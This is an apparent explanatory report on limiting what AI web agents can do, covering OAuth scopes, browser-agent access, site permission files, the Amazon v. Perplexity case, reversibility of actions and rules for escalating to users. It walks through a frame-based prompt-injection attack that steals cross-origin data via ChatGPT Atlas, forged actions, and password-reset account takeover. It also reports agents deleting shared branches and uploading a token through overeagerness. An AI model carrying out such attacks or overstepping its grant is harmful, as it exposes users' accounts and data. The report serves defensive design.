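Kim can then use the consent screen to approve €240 for this hotel, rather than an ordinary scope such as "make payments". The payment service enforces this limit, so it is as firm as any other OAuth limit. But the extension works only with services that have defined these types of request and check every field. Gmail's scopes, for example, don't let a user name the permitted recipients. Until more services support such details, most users will depend on limits in the application, and the reliability of those limits depends on its developer.

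### An agent in a logged-in browser

A browser agent skips the consent screen. If Kim signed in to the bank, the mailbox and the booking site weeks ago and never signed out, the agent can use all three sessions, and no scope limits it to reading bank statements and prevents it from making transfers.

Browsers strictly limit how web pages can use these sessions. Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin can't read or change content from another. If Kim has a bank and a shady download site open in two tabs, the download site can't see the balance. The policy doesn't restrict an agent that can read and type in both tabs.

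In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested what happens to the policy in seven products. They built test pages on separate domains, gave each agent the same tasks by hand, and recorded what it read and did. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, so some of the products have probably changed since.

| Agent | Read frames from another site | Typed on the page when the user asked | Followed instructions in the page | Read passwords shown as dots |
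|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | no | with permission | with permission | no |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |

All seven products had access to pages as they appear to the logged-in user. Atlas in Agent Mode had this access only after the user chose a "logged in" setting, which then stayed on.

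#### The attack on ChatGPT Atlas

The study's main attack uses a frame, which is a part of one web page that displays content from another site:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame showing a page from the user's bank.
2. The user asks the agent to summarize what is on the screen.
3. Text on the attacker's page tells the agent to include the frame's content and enter the summary in a form.
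4. The agent reads the bank's content, which the attacker's own code can't do, and types it in.
5. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the content.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner made this attack work on Atlas in Agent Mode, both in this form and in reverse, with a frame stealing from the page around it. The reverse is more worrying in practice because many ordinary pages contain frames with advertisements, and an attacker can buy an advertisement, whereas most banks don't let other sites show their pages in a frame.

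The result shows that nothing in the browser's design stopped the data from crossing between origins. It is weaker evidence of how easily a stranger could start the attack. When the researchers tested whether agents obey text in a page, they asked each agent to do what the page instructed, which most users would be much less likely to do. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection. The evidence does have that gap, but it's an odd reason to dismiss the finding, since OpenAI itself expects prompt injection to remain a problem.

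#### What the other browsers lacked

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the other conditions for the attack, because they read frames from other sites and could type on the page. The researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them, but they didn't try hard to find one. All three agents refused to follow the test page's instructions, and they might refuse a cleverer attempt too. But that refusal comes from the model's training, so in these products the separation between Kim's bank and a stranger's page depends entirely on the model refusing such instructions.

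The same conditions allow an attacker to forge actions as well as steal data. A page could have the agent fill in and submit a form on another site where the user is signed in. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with access to every site, stood out because it could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. The researchers used this ability to show a forged action, again without a working injection. Google designed Agent Origin Sets to prevent this kind of crossing between sites, but Gemini still read the frames in these tests.

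Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents much less access. Firefox was the most restrictive, because its agent received only the text of the outer page, in a prompt the user could see. Edge's Copilot did read the user's other open tabs without asking, but it couldn't type on a page, so it had no direct way to send out what it had read.

One of the study's attacks needs no prompt injection. Several agents kept a history of earlier conversations and mixed up which site information had come from. If Kim once asked about a fake bank page, the agent might later give the fake page's phone number as the bank's. A rule about which sites the agent may contact wouldn't prevent this, because the false number is already in its memory.

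The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner are a little milder on their website, last updated in April 2026, where they advise caution in general and warn particularly against Claude for Chrome. A sensible middle course is to give the agent a separate browser profile signed in only to the sites the task needs. For the Lisbon booking, this would be the booking site, so a hostile hotel review could at worst lead the agent to misuse the user's account there, not their bank account.

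### Keeping passwords away from the model

A browser can use a password without showing it to the model. Parker explained in December 2025 that Chrome's agent must get the user's confirmation before it signs in to a site with Google Password Manager, and that the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. The browser fills in the password, and the agent continues from the next page.

If the model never has Kim's password, no prompt injection can get the model to reveal it. This matters because a stolen password works from any computer, may open other accounts where Kim has used it, and keeps working until Kim changes it. But once the site has accepted the login, the agent can do everything that Kim's session allows, so withholding the password doesn't prevent the agent itself from misusing the account.

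A password manager hides only stored passwords from the agent. Claude for Chrome and Atlas could read a password that the user had typed into a page, even though the screen showed dots. A user who signs in by hand while the agent has access to the page may therefore expose the password.

### The user's permission and the site's permission

So far, the permission has come from Kim, but the website's owner may also object to some of what an agent does. A hotel might welcome agents that check prices but not ones that reserve forty rooms and cancel them the next day, and a forum's owner may not want any automated posts. In the scheme for combining layers, the site is one more layer, and Kim can't give permission on its behalf.

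#### A file of rules for agents

Websites currently have few ways to express this. They can block everything that looks automated or build a formal interface with keys and tokens, which is too much work for most of them. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a file called `agent-permissions.json` that a site publishes at a standard address. They modelled it on robots.txt, which sites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone.

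The file contains two kinds of rules. A resource rule applies to a particular part of a page and names an operation, such as clicking a button or submitting a form. The hotel could require a person's approval for its booking form:

```
{
  "verb": "submit_form",
  "selector": "#booking",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {"human_in_the_loop": true}
}
```

Other modifiers limit how often an agent may do something, for example by allowing only ten posts an hour. The software that controls the agent's browser can check a resource rule before each click and block the click if the rule forbids it.

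A site writes action rules in ordinary language to cover behavior that no single button represents. One example in the paper is a rule that agents must not send direct messages to users, except to the site's administrators. Software can't check this rule mechanically, so it goes into the model's prompt and depends on the model following it.

Nobody has to obey either kind. Marro and colleagues see the file as a way for well-behaved agents and willing sites to cooperate, which would let sites concentrate on blocking the rest. They wrote a library for agent developers and a tool that generates the file, but present no evidence of how many sites or agents use it. Large search engines respect robots.txt, partly because they need the goodwill of the sites they index, but programs that collect as much data as possible often ignore it.

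A hostile site could also use the action rules to plant a prompt injection, so the authors advise treating the file as untrusted text. The agent could also let the file remove permissions but never add them. A rule that forbids direct messages is safe to follow even if an attacker wrote it, since the worst outcome is an unfinished task. A rule that requires an action, such as entering the user's phone number, could be an attack, so the agent should need the user's approval before following it.

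#### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts in California are now deciding whether an AI agent may act in a user's account with the user's permission but without the site's. Perplexity makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can sign in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It accused the company of covertly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

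Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and an older case seemed to support it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Power Ventures, which used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The court held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's access, and that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing after a formal warning. In March 2026, a district judge applied this reasoning to Comet and temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon.

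On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the court found that the Amazon customer had accessed the computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarizes the court's reasoning that access means entering a computer system and that the statute refers to a person, not a software tool.

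Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes how the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. On the evidence before the court, the user's browser contacted Amazon, but Perplexity's servers never did. These details mattered a lot to the ruling, so a court might decide differently about an agent that ran in its maker's cloud and contacted Amazon from there.

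The court kept its decision narrow, saying that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, points out that if the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon may be able to hold the user responsible.

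Amazon asked the full court to reconsider in a filing that called the tool "uniquely reckless" (covered in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the August ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a Meta assistant, the evening before. Muse users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to as customers.

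*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge thought a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity broke any law or contract.

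The August ruling stopped Amazon from using the hacking law to keep Comet out, at least for now, but it didn't oblige Amazon to serve an agent. A site can still block an agent with a pop-up, as Muse's users found, and may do so for reasons the user doesn't share. Marro and colleagues expect online shops to welcome agents and sites that depend on advertising to be less keen. Amazon, which is both, complains that agents bypass its personalized pages. Perplexity says Amazon's real objection is that agents can't see advertisements.

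Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because they are kept in secure storage and used without being shown to the agent. Both statements could be true, since a company can hide a password from the model and still keep a copy on its servers. Users of any product that adopts Chrome's separation therefore have reason to ask who holds the password as well as whether the model can read it.

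### Messages and payments need separate grants

The booking and the email in the Lisbon task need different limits. For a payment, the important ones are the payee, the amount and the number of charges. For a message, they are the recipient and what the agent may include. Two grants can hold these limits:

```
(booking agent, browser, {www.hotel.example},
 {book one room for at most €240}, {Kim's login}, until 18:00 on 1 November)

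(booking agent, mail tool, {the colleague's address},
 {send one message with the dates}, {Kim's mail token}, until 18:00 on 1 November)
```

These limits are easy to write down but take some work to enforce. The mail tool can check the recipient and count the messages. Nobody can write a reliable filter for "only the dates", but with one known recipient the harm from a bad message is small. The booking site probably has no setting for a spending limit, so it is best to set one outside the site. Some banks issue virtual cards with a maximum amount. If Kim stores one with a limit of €240 in the booking account and removes the other cards, the bank will refuse a larger charge whatever the agent clicks on.

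A payment mandate would let shops and banks check such a limit. It is a signed record of what the user has authorized an agent to buy, such as one room in Lisbon for two nights at no more than €240. An OAuth token lets a service accept a request, but a mandate can also serve as evidence if Kim and the hotel later disagree about who ordered what. Google's AP2, which appeared in 2025, uses such mandates. Marro and colleagues list AP2 and x402, a payment scheme from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, as ways for agents to pay through structured interfaces. Neither helps much on a shop's ordinary checkout page, where a browser agent looks like any customer using a stored card.

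The two grants are also less separate than they look. An email telling a supplier to go ahead with an order can cost more than any hotel room, and a limit on card payments won't prevent it. Read access to the mailbox is even riskier if the agent also has a browser. Many sites let anyone who can open the account holder's email reset the password, so an agent that can request a reset in the browser and read the link in Kim's inbox can get into accounts that Kim never included in any grant. If the agent needs the mailbox only for the hotel's confirmation, the mail tool should show it only messages from the hotel.

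## Which web actions cannot be undone

Kim lets an agent book a room under a spending cap and email one colleague. The agent can stay within both limits and still book the wrong nights or send the colleague the wrong dates. Kim can probably cancel the room, perhaps for a fee, but once the colleague has read the email, Kim can only send a correction. These limits restrict the size of a mistake, but they don't determine whether Kim can undo it.

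### Three classes of action

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, describe TaskVM, a prototype that shows users what an agent has changed in their applications and what they can still recover. It sorts actions into three classes:

- A reversible action leaves no trace once the agent undoes it. Ticking a box on an unsubmitted form is an example.
- A compensatable action has a lasting effect that a second action can offset, as when a cancellation message follows a mistaken notification.
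- An irreversible action permanently changes something, such as by deleting an account's archives or settling a payment.

The idea of compensation comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into smaller transactions and pairs each one with a compensating transaction. If a travel company's software reserves a flight and then a room but can't find a rental car, it cancels the room and then the flight. The customer again has no bookings, but the airline may have kept a fee and the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime.

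TaskVM works in a similar way. When a user asks for a rollback, it reads the log of completed actions, shows which ones it can reverse or offset, and marks the rest as irreversible. In a test using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that required it. Two simpler agents using the same model failed in all 8 of theirs, but they had no restore command, so the comparison is less informative than TaskVM's two failures. Those failures show that an agent may fail to undo an action even when undoing it is possible.

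Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) prove in *Revisable by Design* that no planning method can avoid the loss from a compensatable action that conflicts with what the user now wants. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. This result follows directly from their definitions, so it is less of a discovery than it sounds, but in practice it means that a more capable model can't recover an email that someone has already received. The loss falls only if developers add ways to cancel, or if the agent leaves irreversible steps until late in the task. For the Lisbon trip, the agent should email the dates only after the hotel has confirmed them.

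Zhai and colleagues also have a fourth class, "idempotent", for actions that change nothing. In HTTP, the word also covers requests that change something, such as DELETE.

### The commit point

While the agent fills in Kim's name and dates on the booking form, it can usually clear the fields and start again. Submitting the form is the commit point, when the hotel's server acts on the form's contents and records a reservation.

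*Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) describes TESSARA, software that writes scripts to test websites and uses the commit point to determine when it may backtrack. TESSARA treats an action as reversible if a limited number of steps, such as closing a dialog or clearing a field, can return the site to an equivalent state with no lasting side effects. It treats buttons such as "Save", "Submit" and "Send" as irreversible by default.

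That default is sensible for software that can stop and make a new plan, but it puts a saved language preference in the same class as a bank transfer. Button labels are also unreliable. "Checkout" may only open a payment page, while "Buy now" on another site may place the order immediately. If a page saves each entry as the agent types, some data reaches the server before the agent presses a button.

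The commit point may also come well before the point of no return. Suppose Kim's room has free cancellation until 18:00 on 7 November. The agent commits to the booking when it submits the form on 1 November, but Kim can still get the money back for another six days. With an email that is sent immediately, the two points are almost the same.

### Temporary and persistent state

An agent that takes a wrong turn on a website often goes back to an earlier page and tries another route. *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the agent does this by reopening an earlier address. This works for navigation, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible changes can make a real reversal impossible. If the agent books a room and then returns to the search results, the booking remains even though the page looks the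 same as before.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of state. Temporary state includes the scroll position, open tabs and the page as the browser displays it. Persistent state includes data on the server, cookies and other information that the browser stores. The paper's agent, also called WebOperator, classifies an action as safe if it changes only temporary state, and as destructive if it changes persistent state.

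"Destructive" covers more than irreversible actions. Logging out counts as destructive because it changes the stored session, but the user can log in again.

WebOperator checks for destructive actions twice:

1. Before an action, it looks at what the agent is about to press. It flags most buttons and the Enter key, but not links or buttons with labels such as "back" and "search".
2. After the action, it looks at the requests the browser sent. POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE confirms that the action was destructive.

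After a confirmed destructive action, WebOperator rules out returning to any earlier page and plans from the current one. Otherwise, it could go back to an old page and plan as if an action such as a booking had never happened.

In tests on simulated websites, the later check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that WebOperator had flagged beforehand. By this measure, an agent that asked its user about every flagged button would ask unnecessarily almost two times in three. The measure is rough, because the later check counts a search sent by POST as destructive, and neither check flags a "delete" link that uses GET. The later check is more accurate than the first, but it comes too late to prevent the action.

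### Reversibility is separate from read and write access

WebOperator's second check draws much the same line as a method filter. Whether anyone can undo the effects is a separate question:

| | Effects can be undone | Effects cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the hotel's cancellation terms | Open a web address that contains a secret |
| Write | Change the site's language preference | Send a confidential file to the wrong person |

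Opening the cancellation terms changes nothing that Kim would want to undo. Changing the language preference is a write, but Kim can change it back in a few seconds. Opening the address with a secret in it is only a read, but Kim can't get the secret back once an attacker's server has received it. A compensatable write, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, falls between the two columns because Kim can cancel it but has to pay the fee.

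Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent undoing the action must be able to put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A leaked secret always fails the third requirement, so backups can't help. Even a private file can be difficult to restore if other people use it. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then someone else added to it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that person's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

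Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether their reversibility rule catches attacks that a read/write rule misses. They used 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. In 29 of these runs, an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. The read/write rule, which flagged writes, caught 18 of the 29 actions. The reversibility rule caught all 29, because once an agent had read any data, the rule treated requests to unapproved sites as potential leaks. On 1,209 harmless runs, the reversibility rule would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule.

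All 11 additional catches came from treating web fetches as a way to leak data, which supports putting some reads in the right-hand column. This result doesn't show that the rule would stop every attack, because the sample of attacks is small and Waghmare and Sufi replayed old records, so the agents could not react to a refusal.

### Hard cases

Classifying an action requires knowing who can undo it, until when, and what undoing it would take. The answers often depend on a site's terms or on what other people have done since, so the table gives only typical answers.

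| Action | Who can undo it | Until when | Cost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with an undo window | The sender | The window closes, usually within seconds | None | Reversible during the window |
| Deleted public post | The author can remove the post but not readers' copies | Somebody reads it | Depends on what it revealed | Often irreversible |
| Refundable room | The guest | The cancellation deadline | Nothing or a fee | Compensatable until the deadline |
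| Non-refundable room | Nobody, unless the hotel agrees | No fixed time | Up to the full price | Usually irreversible |
| Accepted contract | Usually both parties together | Depends on the terms and the law | Negotiation or a penalty | Compensatable at best |
| Published software package | The publisher or the registry can withdraw it | Somebody downloads it | Other people's programs may stop working | Irreversible after a download |

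#### An email with an undo window

An undo feature for email typically holds a message for a few seconds before sending it. It can't recall a message that has already been sent. The delay helps a person who notices a mistake just after clicking "Send", but it does much less for someone whose agent is working unattended. That person may be asleep, and an agent that hasn't detected a mistake won't cancel the email.

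Researchers classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensatable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put intentionally delivering a message to outsiders in the most severe of their five levels, even if the sender can later delete the stored message.

Whether the effects of an email can be undone depends on what it contains and who receives it, so a single label on the email tool can't be right for every message. If an agent sends a colleague the wrong dates, a correction fixes the problem, provided it arrives before the colleague books a flight. If the agent attaches someone else's payslip, a second message can't make the colleague forget it.

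#### A deleted public post

Deleting a post removes it from the site, but readers may remember it, and some may have taken screenshots. If nobody saw it, the author has lost nothing, but often can't tell whether anyone did.

Some disclosures can't be erased but can be offset. If the agent publishes a password, Kim can change it, which makes the published copy useless. Kim has no comparable remedy for a published home address or medical diagnosis.

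#### Refundable and non-refundable rooms

*POLAR* (2026) describes software that scores how far an agent can undo a proposed action, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The score depends on the kind of undo available:

```
exact inverse                   w
compensation with some loss     w × (1 − loss)
undo only within a limit        w if the limit still holds, otherwise 0
irreversible or outside effect  0
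```

Here w is the weight of the rule that links an action to its undo. If w is 1 and the loss from a cancellation fee is 0.1, booking the room scores 0.9. If cancellation is free until 18:00 on 7 November, the booking scores 1 before the deadline and 0 after it. The score drops even if the agent does nothing, so a classification made at booking can become wrong later.

If an agent books a hotel room for the wrong nights, even free cancellation may not fully undo the mistake. The refund may take several days, and the hotel may have sold its last room for the correct nights.

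Kim can usually cancel a non-refundable room too, but won't get the €240 back. This report defines the booking as irreversible if that loss is unacceptable. A company that books hundreds of rooms might accept it as an ordinary expense, while a student might not. The agent can read the cancellation terms, but somebody has to tell it how large a loss is acceptable.

#### An accepted contract

Clicking "I agree" creates an obligation to another party, and the user usually can't withdraw without that party's consent unless the contract or the law allows it. Some consumer laws give buyers a period in which to cancel, with exceptions, so whether the user can withdraw depends on the country and the purchase.

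An agent may also accept a contract without the required approval. *AgentRelBench*, the benchmark in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), separates unauthorized acts from damage that the available tools can't undo, such as a deletion. In one task, an agent must get a review board's approval before changing a company's computer systems. If it makes the change without approval, resetting the system restores the old setting but doesn't supply the missing approval. Similarly, a supplier might release Kim's employer from a contract the next day at no cost, but the agent would still have signed it without permission.

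#### A published software package

A registry's rules may allow a publisher to withdraw a software package, but copies that other developers have downloaded remain. If the package contained a secret key, withdrawing it doesn't make the key secret again. Other programs may also come to depend on the package and break when it is removed, so withdrawing it later can do more harm. By comparison, delaying a hotel cancellation mainly makes it more expensive.

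#### Records and disagreements

Compensation often depends on information that the agent must save, such as the booking reference for a room. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that none of the benchmarks it discusses scores whether an agent records what it would need to trace and repair an action. These benchmarks count a payment or a deletion as correct if it completes the task. An agent could therefore do well on them without saving the booking reference needed to claim a refund that Kim is entitled to.

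Even careful reviewers may classify the same tool differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents can use, and Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and 6 were less severe. The differences were partly about whether an outsider might notice the action and who could reverse it. We can't tell from one assisted review by a coauthor which ratings were right, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat a tool's class as settled.

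### WebGuard's test of risky actions

An agent can't consult a table of classes for every button on the web, so it has to judge many actions from the page. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, made an early attempt to measure how well models do this. Their dataset contains 4,939 actions from 193 real websites, each with one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
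| SAFE | Trivial effects that the user can undo immediately | Typing a review without posting it, following a link |
| LOW | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Adding an item to a cart, logging out |
| HIGH | Significant or irreversible effects, possibly on others | Posting a review, sending an email, scheduling a test drive |

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for actions that change something. They recorded and labelled each one, and carried it out only if they couldn't otherwise judge its consequences. Any other action on those pages is labelled SAFE by default. Three reviewers then checked the labels and the saved pages. The published counts for the three labels add up to 4,956, slightly more than the stated size of the dataset, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

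Zheng and colleagues showed models a page and a proposed action and asked them to label the action. They mainly measured accuracy across the three labels, but they also reported recall for HIGH, the share of HIGH actions that a model labels correctly. They report that the leading models of the time had less than 60% recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 38% to 59% across the tests, and OpenAI's o3 from 26% to 51%.

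GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was an exception. In one version of the test, it correctly identified between 64% and 80% of HIGH actions but fewer than a quarter of LOW actions. It probably labelled too many ordinary actions HIGH, which would make it tiresome to use as a guard.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,982 of the actions. They kept the other actions for four tests, each with a different kind of unfamiliar material:

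| Test | Unfamiliar material | Actions | HIGH recall before training | HIGH recall after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tail | Rarely visited websites | 143 | 14% | 86% |
| Cross-domain | All social and entertainment sites | 1,669 | 22% | 67% |
| Cross-website | New sites of familiar kinds | 650 | 21% | 90% |
| Cross-action | New actions on familiar sites | 495 | 20% | 83% |

Overall, recall for HIGH actions rose from 20% to 76%, and accuracy across the three labels rose from 37% to 80%. This is a large improvement for a small model, but the model still misses about a quarter of HIGH actions. The Lisbon task has two, the booking and the email. If the model's errors were independent, it would catch both only about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). It did worst on kinds of website it hadn't seen in training, which is a serious weakness for an agent that may visit any site.

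Models also had trouble identifying the step that commits an action. Some labelled an intermediate step in a passport application HIGH, although nothing takes effect until the agent submits the form. Others labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH when it didn't place an order. A guard that makes these mistakes interrupts the user too early and adds to the false alarms that people learn to click through.

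WebGuard's HIGH label also covers serious actions that the user can reverse, such as scheduling a test drive, which the user can usually cancel. The dataset therefore doesn't directly measure how well models recognize irreversible actions. It also provides little evidence about leaks through web addresses, because it labels ordinary navigation SAFE and doesn't include deliberate attacks.

The WebGuard scores are also old, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published results for models released that year. *OSGuard* (2026) uses a similar format for agents that operate a computer, in which a guard judges one proposed action given the task and the state of the screen, but its results would not be directly comparable. Newer models probably do better than those of 2025, given how much they have improved at other tasks, but we don't know how much better, so the 60% figure shouldn't be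 used to describe current agents.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated that 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents had made through its API and had Claude classify each one from its context.

Claude's labels are the main source of uncertainty. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff couldn't read the customers' calls. Claude also couldn't always tell whether an action, such as a cryptocurrency trade, was real or part of a simulation. A different definition of "irreversible" could also change the figure considerably. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensatable.

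The sample covers only one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before it sends anything. Sampling individual calls also gives such long tasks more weight than short ones. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher among agents that book travel or answer customers.

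Even if few calls are irreversible, many tasks can include at least one that is. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 calls would have about a 33% chance of including at least one. Real calls aren't independent, because irreversible actions tend to come at predictable points, such as the end of a task. The agent booking Kim's room might make dozens of harmless calls to compare hotels and only two irreversible ones, to submit the booking and to send the email.

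## When an agent should stop and ask before acting

Before a step like the booking or the email, the agent can escalate, which means handing the decision to a person or a separate reviewer. Escalating too rarely lets more mistakes through, but if the agent asks too often, Kim will start clicking "yes" without reading.

### The argument for asking

The argument for escalation has four premises:

1. Agents make mistakes, and attackers can deceive them.
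2. Some mistakes do damage that nobody can repair.
3. Asking costs less than the loss it prevents on average.
4. The person who gets the question can tell whether the action is a mistake.

If all four are true of an action, the agent should ask before taking it.

There is direct evidence for the first two. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes tests of Operator, an early browser agent. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts similar to those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. In the other five, the model emailed the wrong person, wrongly removed labels from a batch of emails (twice), set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food.

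Those error rates are out of date, but newer agents still misread instructions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that less supervision gives them more room to do so. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated engineering post about the company's coding agent, lists incidents from inside Anthropic. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models, not attackers.

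### A rule for when to ask

The third premise compares two amounts, which gives a simple rule:

```
ask if p × L > c
```

Here p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, L is the loss that would remain after any repair, and c is the loss from asking, including the user's time and any delay.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent picked the wrong nights for Kim's €240 room. Checking the dates takes a minute of Kim's time, worth about €1.

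| Booking | L | p × L | Decision when c is €1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable | €10, for the trouble of cancelling and booking again | €0.50 | Book without asking |
| Non-refundable | €240 | €12 | Ask first |

The agent should ask when the chance of error is greater than c divided by L. This threshold is 10% for the refundable room and about 0.4% for the non-refundable one, so the agent would have to be more than 99.5% sure of the dates to book the non-refundable room without asking.

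The inputs are invented, but the decision about the non-refundable room doesn't depend much on them. Even if p were only 0.5%, the expected loss would be €1.20. The decision is closer for the refundable room, because doubling p would raise the expected loss to the cost of asking. A mistake in that booking also costs only €10 to fix if somebody notices before free cancellation ends at 18:00 on 7 November. The agent should therefore send Kim the booking details straight away, and Kim doesn't need to answer if the dates are right.

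Sometimes the agent shouldn't be the one to estimate p. If a hostile page has convinced it that Kim wants a more expensive hotel, it will put p near zero even though the action is certainly a mistake. Either something that hasn't read the page has to estimate p, or the agent needs a fixed list of actions it must always ask about first.

### Where the premises fail

An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. Kim can't take back an email with the correct dates after the colleague has read it, but Kim wanted to send it. An agent can also do serious harm with an action that is reversible in principle, such as removing labels from thousands of emails when nobody has a record of which email had which label. If the agent stopped to ask before every irreversible action and no others, it would ask some pointless questions and miss some useful ones. The formula avoids this because reversibility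 is only one influence on L.

Waiting can also cause harm that cannot be undone. Suppose the agent finds the last non-refundable room at 2:00 while Kim is asleep. If it waits until morning, there is a 25% chance that somebody else takes the room, and the next best one costs €60 more. The expected cost of waiting is therefore €15. Adding €1 for the minute Kim would spend answering brings c, the cost of asking, to €16. That is more than the €12 expected loss from booking without asking, so the agent should book.

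Kim may not like that answer, but can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the agent may do if a room is about to sell out. The agent should also distrust any urgency that comes from the page. A booking site has a commercial reason to display "only 1 room left", and an attacker can write the same words to keep the agent from asking.

Small steps can add up to a large loss. If the agent buys 30 non-refundable extras for the trip at €8 each, p × L is only €0.40 per purchase, so it never asks and spends €240. Applying the rule to the running total fixes this, as long as the reviewer can see earlier actions. Coding agents have a similar problem with chains of commands. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code treats chained commands as a single action. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer evaluates what the script does.

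### People approve by habit

The fourth premise is the weakest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the product's permission prompts, and the undated engineering post gives 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply approve everything.

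Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor, in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

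The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts with an automatic reviewer. Still, the result is too low to dismiss, and the decline over a session is what habit would produce.

The rule needs another term to account for this. If q is the chance that the person catches a mistake when asked, then asking prevents only that share of the expected loss:

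```
ask if q × p × L > c
```

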